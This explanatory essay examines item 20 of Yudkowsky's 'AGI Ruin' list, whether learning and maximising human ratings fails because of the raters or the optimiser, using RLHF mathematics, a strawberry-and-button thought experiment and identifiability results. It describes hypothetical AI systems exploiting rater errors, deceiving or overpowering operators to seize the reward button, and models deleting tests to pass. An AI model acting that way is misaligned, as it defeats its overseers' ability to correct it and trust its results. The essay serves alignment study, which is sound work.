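# Learning and maximising human ratings: does the failure lie in the environment or in the optimiser?

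## What exactly is claimed about learning and maximising human ratings?

Developers train chatbots and other AI systems partly on human ratings. People score a system's outputs or pick the better of two, and the training process then adjusts the system to produce more of what they rated highly. This method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and most people first saw its results in ChatGPT. Developers can use it without writing down what makes an answer good, which nobody could do for most questions. However, the system learns from the raters' judgement, which is sometimes wrong.

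"AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", published by Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2022, is a numbered list of reasons to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at or above human level across the board, to kill everyone. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which hosts the text. He argues in item 20 that a system that perfectly learned whatever human ratings track, and perfectly maximised it, would exploit the raters' mistakes and kill them. He adds that this is a fact about the environment and not about the optimiser. The optimiser is the trained system that chooses outputs or actions. The environment is everything outside it, including the raters, their errors and the situations that the system could bring about.

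Item 20 makes several claims in just five sentences, and a reader can accept some and reject others. Judging them requires some knowledge of what happens to a rating after a person gives it.

### How ratings train a model

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the method in three steps. Developers begin with a language model that can already follow instructions. They collect human preferences between its answers and use them to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers people will prefer. Finally, they have the language model produce new answers, score those with the reward model, and adjust the language model towards higher scores.

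Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) give a simple example of a comparison, taken from a public dataset, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians that shares its title with the textbook. Asked who the president of South Africa is, one model answers "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions change, so it is worth checking a recent source. The human preferred the longer answer. Raters often mark how strongly they prefer one answer, on a five- or eight-point scale, but developers usually keep only which answer won. As Lambert points out, the winner need not be correct, only preferred to the alternative shown.

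To turn such choices into a score, developers mostly use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. The reward model gives each answer a number $r$, and the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

Equal scores give each answer an even chance of being chosen. A one-point lead gives A a 73% chance, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible. It does this by reducing a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the human's choice. The penalty is about 0.13 if the model scored the chosen answer two points higher than the other, and about 2.13 if it scored it two points lower. Training changes the scores much more in the second case.

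The formula's predictions depend only on the gaps between scores, as Liu and colleagues stress, so adding a hundred to every score changes none of them. A high score therefore means only that people would tend to pick this answer over others. The formula has no term for truth or quality, and the score is whatever number best accounts for people's choices.

The reinforcement learning step then looks for a policy $\pi$, a way of answering prompts, that solves

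$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right).$$

The left-hand term is the average score of the answers $y$ to prompts $x$. The right-hand term measures how far the policy has drifted from the developers' starting model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\tau$ sets how heavily that drift is penalised. Developers include the penalty because, without it, the model may exploit weaknesses of the reward model instead of improving. They therefore limit the maximisation on purpose, which matters when assessing arguments about perfect maximisation.

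The modern form of the method is older than chatbots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used it on simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and took three to five seconds to say which they preferred. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. The researchers described the learned reward as "a latent factor explaining the human's judgments", which is close to Yudkowsky's later point about the best explanation of human answers.

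RLHF is now only one part of the training that follows a language model's pretraining on text. Lambert describes it alongside training on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and training on feedback from other AI models. Leading laboratories still treat human preference data as an advantage over competitors. Item 20 therefore applies directly to RLHF, and to the other methods only to the extent that they also rely on human judgement, for instance when people write the grading criteria.

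### Two kinds of error

*Noise*, Collins's set of notes on decision-making, uses the example of a bathroom scale, which can be wrong in two ways. It may give a different reading each time you step on it, or it may always read four kilograms too heavy. Averaging thirty readings helps with the first error, but with the second it gives a precise answer that is still four kilograms too high.

Metrologists, who study measurement, make the same distinction. Their joint committee for terminology, the JCGM, defines random error as the part of the error that varies unpredictably over repeated measurements, with an average generally assumed to be zero. Systematic error stays constant or varies predictably. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein observe in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error* that a consistent bias supports a prediction about where the next attempt will land. A reward model can learn anything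 that supports a prediction.

Christiano and colleagues allowed for random mistakes by assuming a 10% chance that a person chose between two clips at random. Even a vastly better clip then loses about one comparison in twenty, but it still wins in the long run, so the scores stay in the right order. If raters instead give every longer answer a one-point bonus, whatever it contains, the longer of two equally good answers will win 73% of the time. Collecting more comparisons only makes the estimate of that figure more precise, and the bonus becomes part of the score.

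A systematic error is easy to correct once someone knows about it. If a scale always reads four kilograms too high, its user can subtract four kilograms. But discovering the error takes a second scale or an object of known weight, and no such standard exists for many of the things that people rate.

### Item 20, taken apart

In item 20, Yudkowsky calls human operators "fallible, breakable, and manipulable". He says that raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so learning faithfully from their feedback means learning an unfaithful description of what people prefer. He claims that if you "perfectly learn and perfectly maximize the referent of rewards assigned by human operators", this kills the operators. He adds that the explanation that best predicts human answers also predicts the errors, and calls this a fact "about the environment, not the optimizer".

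That makes four claims:

1. Raters err in regular ways that a short description can capture.
2. Whatever best predicts their ratings includes those errors.
3. A perfect maximiser of the ratings' referent seeks out cases where raters err in its favour, and the raters die of it.
4. This holds whatever the optimiser is like, because it follows from the raters and the world around them.

There is decent evidence that raters make systematic errors, at least in small matters. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) gathers evidence from several collections of ratings in which people tended to choose the longer answer. *compar:IA* (2026), which presents a French government site where the public compares chatbots, warns that raters can be drawn to answers that are long, confident or full of emojis, and can give too much weight to an answer's opening words.

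Flattery is a less certain case. Raters do tend to prefer answers that agree with the user, but the tendency is weaker than the standard account suggests and varies between groups of raters. *Reward Bias Substitution* treats it as settled that annotators systematically reward such answers. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested this by using an AI grader to score how far each answer agreed with the user's claims. In a dataset of paid crowdworkers' choices, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points among visitors to the public comparison site Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 points among annotators recruited across five countries for a project on diverse values. In all three collections, ties were the most common result, and much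 of the gap came from cases where the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

*compar:IA* attributes many of these biases to ordinary tendencies of human judgement rather than to slips in annotation. Perhaps some people just like emojis. Such preferences can still be errors in Yudkowsky's sense, which is relative to "what we'd hoped to transfer". A taste for long answers is an error if the developers hoped to teach accuracy, but not if they hoped to teach whatever people enjoy reading.

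The claim about prediction follows quite naturally if errors are regular, at least for a learner with enough data and capacity. Read strictly, Yudkowsky's closing sentence assigns only this claim to the environment, because "fact about the territory" refers there to the best explanation of human answers, not to anybody's death. Claim 4 as listed above is the broader reading, which the list's title and the neighbouring items suggest, but it needs more support than the narrow one.

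The claim about maximising ratings skips a step. Even if the highest scores lie where raters make mistakes, a rater who overvalues long, confident answers would just get extremely long and confident ones. That is tiresome, and on a medical question it could be dangerous, but it does not amount to killing the raters. For that, the system must have options that act on the raters themselves or on the wider world, and enough power to use them. Item 20 mentions only that operators are breakable, and the items just before it supply the rest of the argument.

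### The neighbouring items

In item 18 Yudkowsky argues that a reward signal is not a reliable ground truth about whether an output was good. The signal reaches the system through a causal chain that includes people, and the system can get the same high reward by doing what they wanted or by acting to "deceive, corrupt, or replace the human operators".

Item 19 is more general. According to Yudkowsky, nobody knows how to use rewards and sensory inputs to make a system care about particular things in the world, as opposed to fairly shallow functions of its inputs. In his example, no one can name a function of a webcam's picture that gives the right result only when the people outside the frame are safe. He uses the phrase "a fact about the territory" here too, this time for the claim that any given input could come from some lethal environment.

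Items 18 and 19 would hold even if raters never misjudged an answer, because an infallible rater can still be overpowered and a webcam can still show a painted backdrop. Item 20 adds a problem that requires no tampering. An honest rater, whom nobody has threatened or bribed, sees two answers and sincerely prefers the worse one, and a good model of that rater could have predicted the error.

*DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* gives the views of eight team members on the whole list. Item 18 was among those they agreed with most. On item 19, one member accepted that there is no principled way to point a system at things in the world, but also saw no great examples of the attempt failing. The two members who commented on item 20 accepted the statement but doubted what follows from it. One called it misleading because a major hope is to make the oversight process smarter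 than the model, so that the model cannot easily exploit the remaining errors. The other was unsure whether people could build enough self-correction into the parts of human feedback that matter most.

### What the ratings refer to

Much depends on what "referent" means, because a rating involves three different things that could be maximised. In the question about South Africa's president, suppose the rater has not followed the news and finds the name Zuma familiar. The rater means to reward a correct answer, but judges the Zuma answer to be the better one. The database then holds a record of a click, which normally matches the judgement but may not, since fingers slip and files get altered.

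If the system perfectly maximised what raters mean to reward, it would name the sitting president whatever the rater believed, and it would have no reason to fool anyone. Item 20's conclusion then does not follow, or at least not because of the raters' errors. A standard that people apply to one answer at a time might still be terrible to pursue across a whole planet, because people care about more than accurate answers. The difficulty would now be in learning, since the system would have to infer the raters' intention from the ratings alone, and in this example the ratings contradict that intention.

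If the system learns what raters judge, it looks for whatever people would rate highest, including where they are mistaken. This reading fits Yudkowsky's own words best, since item 20 describes what the system learns as "a psychological concept" that predicts higher scores in the cases where people err. It also matters whose judgement counts. If the target is the judgement of the raters as they were during training, the system gains nothing by changing or harming them, though it may well choose a disastrous plan that they would have rated highly. If the target is the judgement of whoever does the rating later, the system also gains by making the raters easier to please.

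On the last reading, the system maximises the recorded rating. The rater is only one of several causes of that rating, and an unreliable one. Seizing the record therefore works better than pleasing anybody, and people who might take it back are a threat. In item 19, Yudkowsky describes this strategy as striking before anyone knows there is a battle, then keeping control of the "reward button". Death follows most directly on this reading, but the argument doesn't depend on the raters' systematic errors, because a rater with perfect judgement would be in just as much danger.

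So item 20's premise, about regular errors, best fits the reading on which ratings are what people judge, while its conclusion, about killing, best fits the reading on which ratings are what gets recorded. One can connect the two by supposing that the system pursues the raters' verdicts and has the power to shape the raters or to carry out plans they misjudge. Anyone who defends the argument should state this extra assumption about the system's options.

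### Two ways to test "about the environment"

Asking what would change the outcome gives the phrase "about the environment, not the optimizer" a fairly plain meaning.

Suppose the raters and the available options stay fixed while the optimiser varies, either because systems of different designs are trained on the same ratings or because they maximise to different degrees. If they all end up exploiting the same errors, the optimiser's design makes no difference and Yudkowsky's phrase is apt. If only some do, the optimiser is part of the explanation. But once the argument stipulates perfect learning and perfect maximising of the same referent, hardly anything is left to vary. Two perfect maximisers of one function over one set of options must reach the same score, and can differ only in how they break ties. At that limit the phrase is close to true by definition. It is informative about real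 systems only if they come near the limit, or if the trouble starts well before it.

Alternatively, one could keep the optimiser fixed and vary the raters, by giving them more time, more knowledge or better tools, or by recruiting different people. If the harm shrinks as their errors do, the environment matters, as Yudkowsky says, but developers can improve it. If every group of humans leaves some error that a strong optimiser can find, better recruitment will not help.

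Bhattacharjee and colleagues provide some evidence of how errors vary with the raters. For moral or interpersonal claims that the grader marked as invalid, visitors to Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while annotators from five countries favoured the less agreeable one by 2.3 points. The instructions, questions and pairs of answers also differed, so the gap can't be attributed to the raters alone, but it does show that rater error is not fixed. The researchers did not train an optimiser on each group's choices for this comparison, so it leaves open how a system trained on those choices would behave.

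Neither test is quite as simple as it sounds, because it is hard to hold a system's options fixed. A chatbot that can only print text and a system that can hire people and move money operate in the same world, but they can bring about very different situations. Whether that difference belongs to the environment or the optimiser is partly a matter of definition, and some of the disagreement over item 20 may be about which definition to use.

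### An "if" that the same list denies

In item 20, Yudkowsky describes what would happen if a system perfectly learned and perfectly maximised the referent of the ratings. He does not claim there that training produces such a system, and in item 16 he says that it does not. Even training hard on an exact loss function (the quantity that training reduces), he writes, does not give the AI an explicit internal representation of that function that it keeps pursuing in new situations. His example is that evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans do not explicitly pursue that.

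Items 16 and 20 are consistent. Together they imply that training will probably not give you a system that pursues the ratings, and that you would not want one if it did. According to item 18, which has the same form, strong optimisation of the reward signal kills you even if the system ends up perfectly aligned to that signal. Given item 16, item 20 is an objection to a goal, against anyone who hopes that a system faithful to its ratings would be safe. Anyone who cites it as a forecast of what today's training will produce has to reject item 16.

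Item 16 was also among the points on which the eight DeepMind researchers agreed most, but one of them thought its strict wording was more false than true. That respondent commented that optimising for a loss function does generally push a system's inner workings further towards that goal, even if it doesn't produce the exact goal. If that is right, the condition in item 20 can be partly met, and what happens then matters as much as what happens when it is fully met.

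Yudkowsky limits the claim further in his preamble, where he says that none of the difficulties on the list is meant to be impossible in principle. He thinks that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, full of simple ideas that work, could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. In his view, the problems are lethal because people must solve them in limited time and on the first try that counts. Item 20 can therefore be entirely correct about perfect maximisers of human ratings, and people could still avoid the problem by building something else.

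## Why would the best explanation of the ratings include the raters' errors?

The reason given in item 20 is that whatever best predicts human answers also predicts the mistakes in them. Yudkowsky explained this reasoning at greater length in *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles on mathematics and AI alignment.

### A strawberry, a button and a banana peel

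In the article, an AI's task is to put a strawberry on a pedestal in front of its webcam. A person could do this by buying one at a supermarket. To teach the AI what counts as success, User1 puts various objects on the pedestal, and User2 presses a button whenever the object looks like a strawberry. After training, the AI will fetch or make objects itself, and the developers want it to put real strawberries on the pedestal.

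A chain of causes runs from the fruit to the label. A farm grows a strawberry, User1 carries it to the pedestal, and User2 sees it, decides that it is a strawberry, and presses the button. The developers mean to point at the strawberry, and User2's judgement and hand are the finger they point with, hence the title.

From the resulting data, the AI might learn "objects that come from strawberry farms", "strawberries", "things that make User2 think of a strawberry" or "any events that end with the button going down". If User2 never makes a mistake and every strawberry comes from a farm, all four concepts fit the data equally well.

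Yudkowsky's central claim is that mistakes break this tie in favour of the concepts nearer the button, which he calls downstream. A strawberry on the pedestal usually causes a press, so a good model of what causes presses already includes strawberries. But a concept of the fruit alone can't account for anything that happens after the fruit arrives, such as bad light or a tired User2. An upstream concept like the fruit may be simpler, but it can't fit the labels better.

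In his example, User2 slips on a banana peel and hits the button while a scarf is on the pedestal. Facts about strawberries and farms don't explain that label, and neither does User2's psychology, because User2 never mistook the scarf for a strawberry. To fit every label, an AI must learn that positive labels are more likely when there is a banana peel on the control room floor. Similarly, if some convincing fakes get into the training set, the best boundary between "pressed" and "not pressed" depends on what makes a human believe that something is a strawberry. The fakes are closer to what item 20 describes, because a good fake would fool most people on most days, while a slip is an accident.

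Experiments won't tell the AI what people meant, because they interfere with the channel that was supposed to carry that information. Suppose the AI can't decide between "strawberry" and "whatever User2 takes for a strawberry", so it makes a plastic strawberry and watches. When User2 presses the button, this supports the second hypothesis, although people meant the first. If the AI then tests whether User2's beliefs matter at all by building a robot to press the button, the result favours "whatever presses the button". Adding a User3 to watch for fakes and override the label doesn't solve the problem, because the AI can model User3 too, and then fool or bypass them.

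This failure may not show up early. An AI that understands fruit but not people can't form the concept of what User2 would believe, so it may learn about strawberries and behave well. Once it comes to understand User2, it can form that concept, which fits the same labels better. Yudkowsky calls this kind of failure a "context disaster", in which a system works during development and goes wrong once it has become more capable. If he is right, good behaviour from a system that doesn't yet understand its raters is weak evidence of how it will behave once it understands them.

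### What a wrong prediction costs

The argument about fit has an exact version, which uses the same logarithmic penalty that developers use to train reward models. Suppose raters approve a certain kind of answer with probability $p$, and the model predicts approval with probability $q$. With logarithms to base 2, so that the penalty comes out in bits, the average penalty per rating is

$$-p\log_2 q-(1-p)\log_2(1-q) \;=\; H(p)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q).$$

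The entropy $H(p)$ is the expected loss of even a perfect predictor, because nobody can foresee each individual rating. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, which also measures a language model's drift from its starting point in RLHF, is the extra expected loss from predicting $q$ when the truth is $p$. It is zero when $q=p$ and positive otherwise. One can check this by differentiating the left-hand side with respect to $q$, which gives $\left(-p/q+(1-p)/(1-q)\right)/\ln 2$. This derivative is zero only at $q=p$.

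Here $p$ is the probability that raters approve an answer, not the probability that it is right. If raters approve confident wrong answers 80% of the time, the best prediction is 80%, with an average loss of 0.72 bits. A model that has all the facts right but overestimates the raters' accuracy, and so predicts only 5% approval for such answers, has an average loss of 3.47 bits. A model that assigns zero probability to raters approving a wrong answer incurs an infinite loss the first time they do.

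In item 21 of the list that MIRI hosts, Yudkowsky writes that reality "hits back" when a system makes wrong predictions, and that training repairs whatever produced them. The same applies to beliefs about raters, so training corrects too much trust in them just as it would correct a mistake about the weather.

The formula also separates the two kinds of error from the previous section. Random errors raise $H(p)$, which is the same for every model, so learning can't reduce it. Systematic errors add to $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ for any model that ignores them, and a model can remove that increase by learning them.

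Yudkowsky's point about downstream concepts follows from a standard result, the data-processing inequality. Let $S$ stand for what is really on the pedestal, $V$ for what User2 believes is there, and $B$ for whether the button goes down. If $S$ affects $B$ only through $V$, then

$$H(B\mid V)\;\le\; H(B\mid S).$$

Someone who knows what User2 believes is no more uncertain about the button than someone who knows what is on the pedestal. The two are equally uncertain if, for example, User2's belief always matches the facts. A learner that cannot work out what User2 believes gets no benefit from this, so the problem may not appear until the system understands people.

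### Ten thousand ratings

These results identify the best possible prediction, but a real learner has limited data and may never find it. A made-up example illustrates the quantities involved.

Suppose raters mark 10,000 answers as right or wrong. They misjudge 5% of the 9,500 ordinary answers. The other 500 are wrong but confidently worded, and the raters approve 80% of them. In total, the raters misjudge 475 + 400 = 875 answers, or 8.75%.

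A simple explanation of the ratings is that raters recognise correct answers, with the same 8.75% error rate on all answers. A longer explanation adds that raters approve 80% of wrong answers that sound confident and misjudge only 5% of everything else. Encoding the ratings takes $10{,}000\times H(0.0875)$, about 4,281 bits, under the simple explanation. Under the longer one it takes $9{,}500\times H(0.05)+500\times H(0.2)$, about 3,082 bits, which is roughly 1,200 fewer.

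| What happened | Number of answers | Probability under the plain explanation | Probability with the clause | Bits the clause saves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer, judged correctly | 9,025 | 91.25% | 95% | 524 |
| Ordinary answer, misjudged | 475 | 8.75% | 5% | −383 |
| Confident wrong answer, approved | 400 | 8.75% | 80% | 1,277 |
| Confident wrong answer, rejected | 100 | 91.25% | 20% | −219 |

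Most of the saving comes from 4% of the answers, the confident wrong ones that raters approved. But 575 ratings count against the clause. In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a dialogue about item 20, one participant wonders whether, in the limit, every training signal is at least weak evidence for the rating process over a naive reading of the data. This is true on average but not of every rating. When a rater rejects a confident wrong answer, that rating gives about two bits of evidence for the plain explanation.

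The clause also makes the explanation longer, so the explanation takes more bits to write down. Under the principle of minimum description length, the best explanation is the one that minimises the combined length of the explanation and the data encoded with its help. The clause is therefore worth adding if it takes under about 1,200 bits, or 150 characters of plain text at eight bits each. "Raters usually approve wrong answers that sound confident" has 57 characters, which makes 456 bits. At a saving of 0.12 bits per rating, it would take about 3,800 ratings to offset that added length.

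Including errors with no pattern would never save bits overall. If the 500 answers had nothing in common, the explanation would have to list them. Specifying which 500 out of 10,000 takes about 2,860 bits, more than twice what the list would save. Item 20 therefore depends on its claim that raters' errors are "compactly describable".

With only 100 ratings, the clause saves 12 bits on average, though chance can shift this by about seven either way. A learner that prefers short explanations should therefore keep the explanation without the clause and treat the raters' bias towards confidence as noise.

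By the same reasoning, the banana peel is a poor example of something worth learning. If the AI already assigns a 1% chance to User2's hand slipping on any press, a single slip takes 6.6 bits to encode, and adding a clause about banana peels to the explanation can't save more than that. An AI that learned the clause anyway would be overfitting, or mistaking an accident for a pattern. Yudkowsky's claim about the peel holds for a learner that maximises its fit to the training cases however complex its explanation becomes. It would hold for more learners if User2 slipped every week.

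The length of description a clause needs depends on what the learner already knows. The 57 characters are enough only for a system that has concepts of raters, wrongness and confidence. A system that had to define confidence from scratch would need a far longer description. In Bayesian terms, each extra bit of description halves the prior, which is the probability that a learner gives to an explanation before it sees the data.

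Capacity matters too, because a learner can't add a clause that it has no way to express. But a weak learner may still pick up the raters' errors. Both explanations in the example assume that the learner can tell which answers are correct. If it can't, it has to rely on features that it can detect, such as tone, and it may learn the raters' preference for confidence without ever representing it as a mistake. The problem would then start early, rather than late as in the strawberry story.

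The thresholds above are illustrations, because training a real neural network doesn't select explanations by their length in bits. It favours some patterns over others in ways that theory only partly captures, and large networks can memorise many random quirks of their data. We need experiments on networks trained with faulty labels to find out how soon they start copying the raters' errors.

A learner can learn a systematic error only if the raters make one, and when it does so depends on its data, prior and capacity. Yudkowsky is therefore right on the narrow reading of item 20's last sentence, because the best predictive explanation includes the raters' errors. But the better explanation in this example still contains the concept "correct", with an added clause about confidence, so it did not have to replace correctness with psychology. An explanation in terms of what raters believe could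 make exactly the same predictions, and the prediction penalty does not favour either form.

### A ready-made model of people

Paul Christiano, lead author of the 2017 work that taught a simulated robot to do backflips, rejects much of Yudkowsky's list but accepts a good part of this step. *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) includes the claim, as Agreement 16, that an AI more robustly learns a good model of its environment and the consequences of its actions than a habit such as being nice. Even if developers train the AI to imitate records of what a person would do when trying to be nice, Christiano thinks it more likely that the AI eventually learns to imitate the physical process that produced the records. Real records also contain mistakes, so training actively favours predicting that process.

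This is only a partial concession. "Eventually" doesn't give a date, and Christiano calls Yudkowsky "pretty sloppy" about how systems behave outside their training data. In Christiano's view those questions are subtle, and researchers mostly don't know the answers yet. Christiano also denies that current methods have to keep working through a sudden jump from low to high intelligence, since developers can keep training a system as it improves. That would make the context disaster less severe. If the AI comes to understand User2 during training, the developers at least have a chance to notice the change, although a fake strawberry good enough to fool User2 might fool them too.

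In a footnote about earlier work on getting AI systems to report what they know, Christiano goes further than item 20 and points out that an AI could learn to copy human errors even if its training data contained none. An AI that understands the world already has a model of a human, which it can quickly reuse to predict human judgements. It would then match the correct ratings during training and copy human errors in new situations where people make them. Christiano expects that even without such a model, it would be simpler for a very complex and alien AI to learn from scratch what a human would say than to learn how its own concepts correspond to ours.

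If the ratings in the worked example were flawless, a clause about errors would save no bits, so only the length of the explanations would matter. If the AI already has a detailed model of people, referring to it may take fewer bits than spelling out what "correct" means. *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* reaches a similar conclusion about omniscient raters. Such raters would remove most of the problem, but training would not determine whether the AI ends up wanting happy humans or ratings that indicate happy humans. That would depend on other factors, such as a preference for simpler concepts.

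Simplicity could also favour the intended concept, at least for a while. One participant in the dialogue argues that early in training the AI has no clear model of how people produce the ratings, and that "don't hurt the humans" is a much more natural idea. That idea might take hold before the AI learns the model that predicts the ratings better. The other participant replies that a more general intelligence would rely less on such early habits than people do, but concedes that this depends on how AI develops.

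A commenter who endorsed almost all of Christiano's list accepted the general point of agreement 16 but had reservations. They wanted to know more about the system and its training before judging whether it would learn a model of consequences or just niceness, and expected to stay quite uncertain even with those details. That seems fair, because the mathematics shows which concept is favoured as ratings accumulate, but not how many ratings a particular system needs or what it has already learned by then.

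### Pointing past the finger

Yudkowsky suggests several remedies in the strawberry article and has doubts about each. One is conservatism, which means keeping the AI close to the examples that people approved. If User1 bought all the training strawberries at a supermarket, a conservative AI would buy the same brand from the same shop.

In Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary*, someone says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a concept and that 4, 14 and 28 don't. "All odd numbers" fits these answers, but it also lets in −1 and 9⁹⁹⁹. "Prime numbers between 3 and 19" is only a little more complicated and lets in far less. Similarly, the article says that if an AI learns the simplest concept of a burrito that fits its examples, developers have to show it burritos poisoned with botulinum, then ricin, then radioactive iodine, and hope they have thought of everything. A narrow concept drawn around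 five ordinary burritos might exclude all these poisons without such examples. But a powerful optimiser may search for dangerous cases that still fit the narrow concept.

A more basic limit of conservatism is that staying close to approved examples protects against strange new cases, but not against errors already among those examples. In the worked example, the approved answers include 400 that are confident and false.

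Alternatively, the AI could notice that the labels are ambiguous and ask what they mean. Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions* retells a fable about a neural network that was supposed to recognise tanks in a forest. All the photographs with tanks were taken on sunny days and all those without were taken on cloudy days, so the network learned to recognise sunshine. A person looking at the same photographs might have asked whether the labels referred to the tanks or the weather.

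An AI could similarly ask whether people meant strawberries or things that make people think of strawberries. It would have to ask in words, or describe an imagined case in enough detail for User2 to see that the fruit is plastic, because trying out real objects would run into the fake strawberry problem again. The answer would still come from the same fallible people, so they would have to understand the question.

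The most direct remedy is to have the AI learn a simple relation between the object and the button, and to prevent that relation from passing through its model of User2 or of the button's mechanics. Yudkowsky thinks current machine learning might allow a first attempt. He worries, though, that a more advanced AI's concept of a strawberry might acquire very complicated "properties of the object" that amount to a hidden model of what fools User2, because this still fits the labels better.

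He doesn't consider this hopeless. An algorithm might detect when its concept of the fruit starts to include facts about the viewer, or gather everything it learns about User2 in one place. Developers might also freeze the complexity of the strawberry concept once the AI has learned it well enough. This would limit the explanation's length in bits, and the limit would have to leave room for the fruit but not for a clause about User2. That clause is only 57 characters long, which suggests that even a little spare room would be too much.

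Yudkowsky also proposes testing such methods on a small scale, with a simulated User2 who makes regular mistakes and an AI that can press the button itself. During the test, the researchers would add new regularities in User2's behaviour, or new ways to reach the button, to imitate a system gaining abilities. Arbital's *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* sets the simpler challenge of building an algorithm that demonstrably pursues the real object even though it could fool its own sensors.

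The problem may not be clear enough to solve in isolation. In the comments on Arbital's *Goal-concept identification*, one reader doubts that anyone can think clearly about it without at least a rough model of the whole system, including what a goal or a concept would be inside it. The reply is that goals and concepts make sense for an idealised agent, whose goal concept specifies the states of the world it tries to bring about, but that a separate goal is harder to identify in a neural network trained by reinforcement learning.

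The comments on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, a reassessment of Yudkowsky's list, discuss the same question for today's language models. One commenter notes that earlier models more often deleted all of a program's tests to get a passing result, much like pressing the button with the pedestal empty. Current models do this less, which the commenter takes as evidence that developers can shift a system's preferences from apparent success towards actual success. Another replies that nobody knows what these preferences are or has a reliable way to choose them. Fewer deleted tests would also fit a model that now pursues a subtler sign of success.

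All of these remedies add something the ratings don't contain, whether a preference for familiar cases, an extra question or a restriction on the form of the answer. Some such addition is unavoidable, because there are proofs that we cannot use behaviour alone to distinguish what people value from the mistakes they make.

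## Can a learner tell what raters value from the mistakes they make?

Even when a learner has a good model of the raters' errors, somebody has to know which parts of the model describe errors before they can be subtracted. In the made-up example of 10,000 ratings, the better explanation contained the concept "correct" and a clause about raters approving 80% of confident wrong answers. A developer could delete the clause and keep the concept, but couldn't tell from the ratings alone that the clause describes a mistake. The ratings would look exactly the same if raters knew that those answers were wrong and liked confident answers anyway.

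In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015), Christiano isolated this problem by assuming a learner with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The learner must find a reasonable approximation to what that person wants. This is the easy version, since real learners have limited data and computing power, but Christiano still considered it wide open.

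For raters, the table would list how each of them would judge every possible answer. A system with this table could reproduce their ratings perfectly, but as Christiano points out, a perfect model of people only lets the system mimic them. To do better than the raters, the system also needs an error model, which identifies the parts of their behaviour to discard. Christiano calls this "the main affair". Predictive accuracy, the usual test of a model, can't show which error model is right, because two error models can predict the same behaviour and disagree about which part of it is a mistake.

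The table already includes what a rater would say when asked, including any admission of a mistake after seeing the evidence. A learner would still have to assume that the rater's second thoughts are a better guide to their values than the first click. That assumption is sensible, but it isn't in the table, and people also change their minds because they are tired or under pressure.

### One click, three explanations

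Suppose that a rater compares two answers about the dose of a drug. One is correct but full of caveats, and the other is wrong but confident. The rater picks the confident one. Here are three explanations:

| What the rater values | How the rater chooses | What would serve those values |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate answers | Takes confidence as a sign of accuracy | Accurate answers, caveats included |
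| Confident answers | Always picks the better option | Confident answers, true or false |
| Inaccurate answers | Takes confidence as a sign of accuracy, and always picks the option that looks worse by the rater's own values | False answers |

The last explanation is absurd, but it predicts this click, and every other click, as well as the explanation at the top of the table does.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) formalise this problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a pair made up of a reward function $R$, which gives a value to each action in each situation, and a planner $p$, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all of the person's rationality and biases. A pair fits the observed behaviour $\pi$ if $p(R)=\pi$.

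Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would turn that reward function into that behaviour. One such planner ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour. Watching the person for longer can't help, because the result holds even if the learner knows the person's behaviour perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann also use an earlier result on corrupted rewards to show that, whatever the learner does, some reward function that fits the behaviour makes its regret (how far it falls short of the best achievable result) at least half of the worst possible.

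Most people would reply that a contrived explanation should lose to a simple one. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the pair. Anyone who has a fitting pair can recover the behaviour by applying the planner to the reward function, so no fitting pair can be much shorter than the behaviour itself. Some trivial pairs come very close to this minimum:

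- The person values nothing, and the planner just outputs the behaviour.
- The person gets one point for doing whatever they in fact do and zero for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the most points.
- The person loses a point for doing what they do, and the planner picks the action with the fewest points.

Each of these pairs needs a description of the behaviour and a few extra lines of code. Applied to ratings, the pair that gives one point for every actual choice implies that raters wanted whatever they clicked on and never make mistakes.

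Reversing signs is cheap as well. If $-p$ is the planner that treats every reward function as its negative, then

$$(-p)(-R)=p(R).$$

The flipped pair is barely longer than the original, so a learner that prefers simpler explanations can't tell a person's values from their exact opposite. The Bradley–Terry formula behind reward models has the same problem. A common version multiplies the gap between two scores by a factor $\beta$, which stands for how reliably people choose the better answer. If you reverse the sign of $\beta$ and of every score, the predictions stay the same. Developers rule out the reversed scores by assuming that $\beta$ is positive, which means that people choose better answers more often than worse ones. Few would dispute this assumption, but it can't be learned from the ratings.

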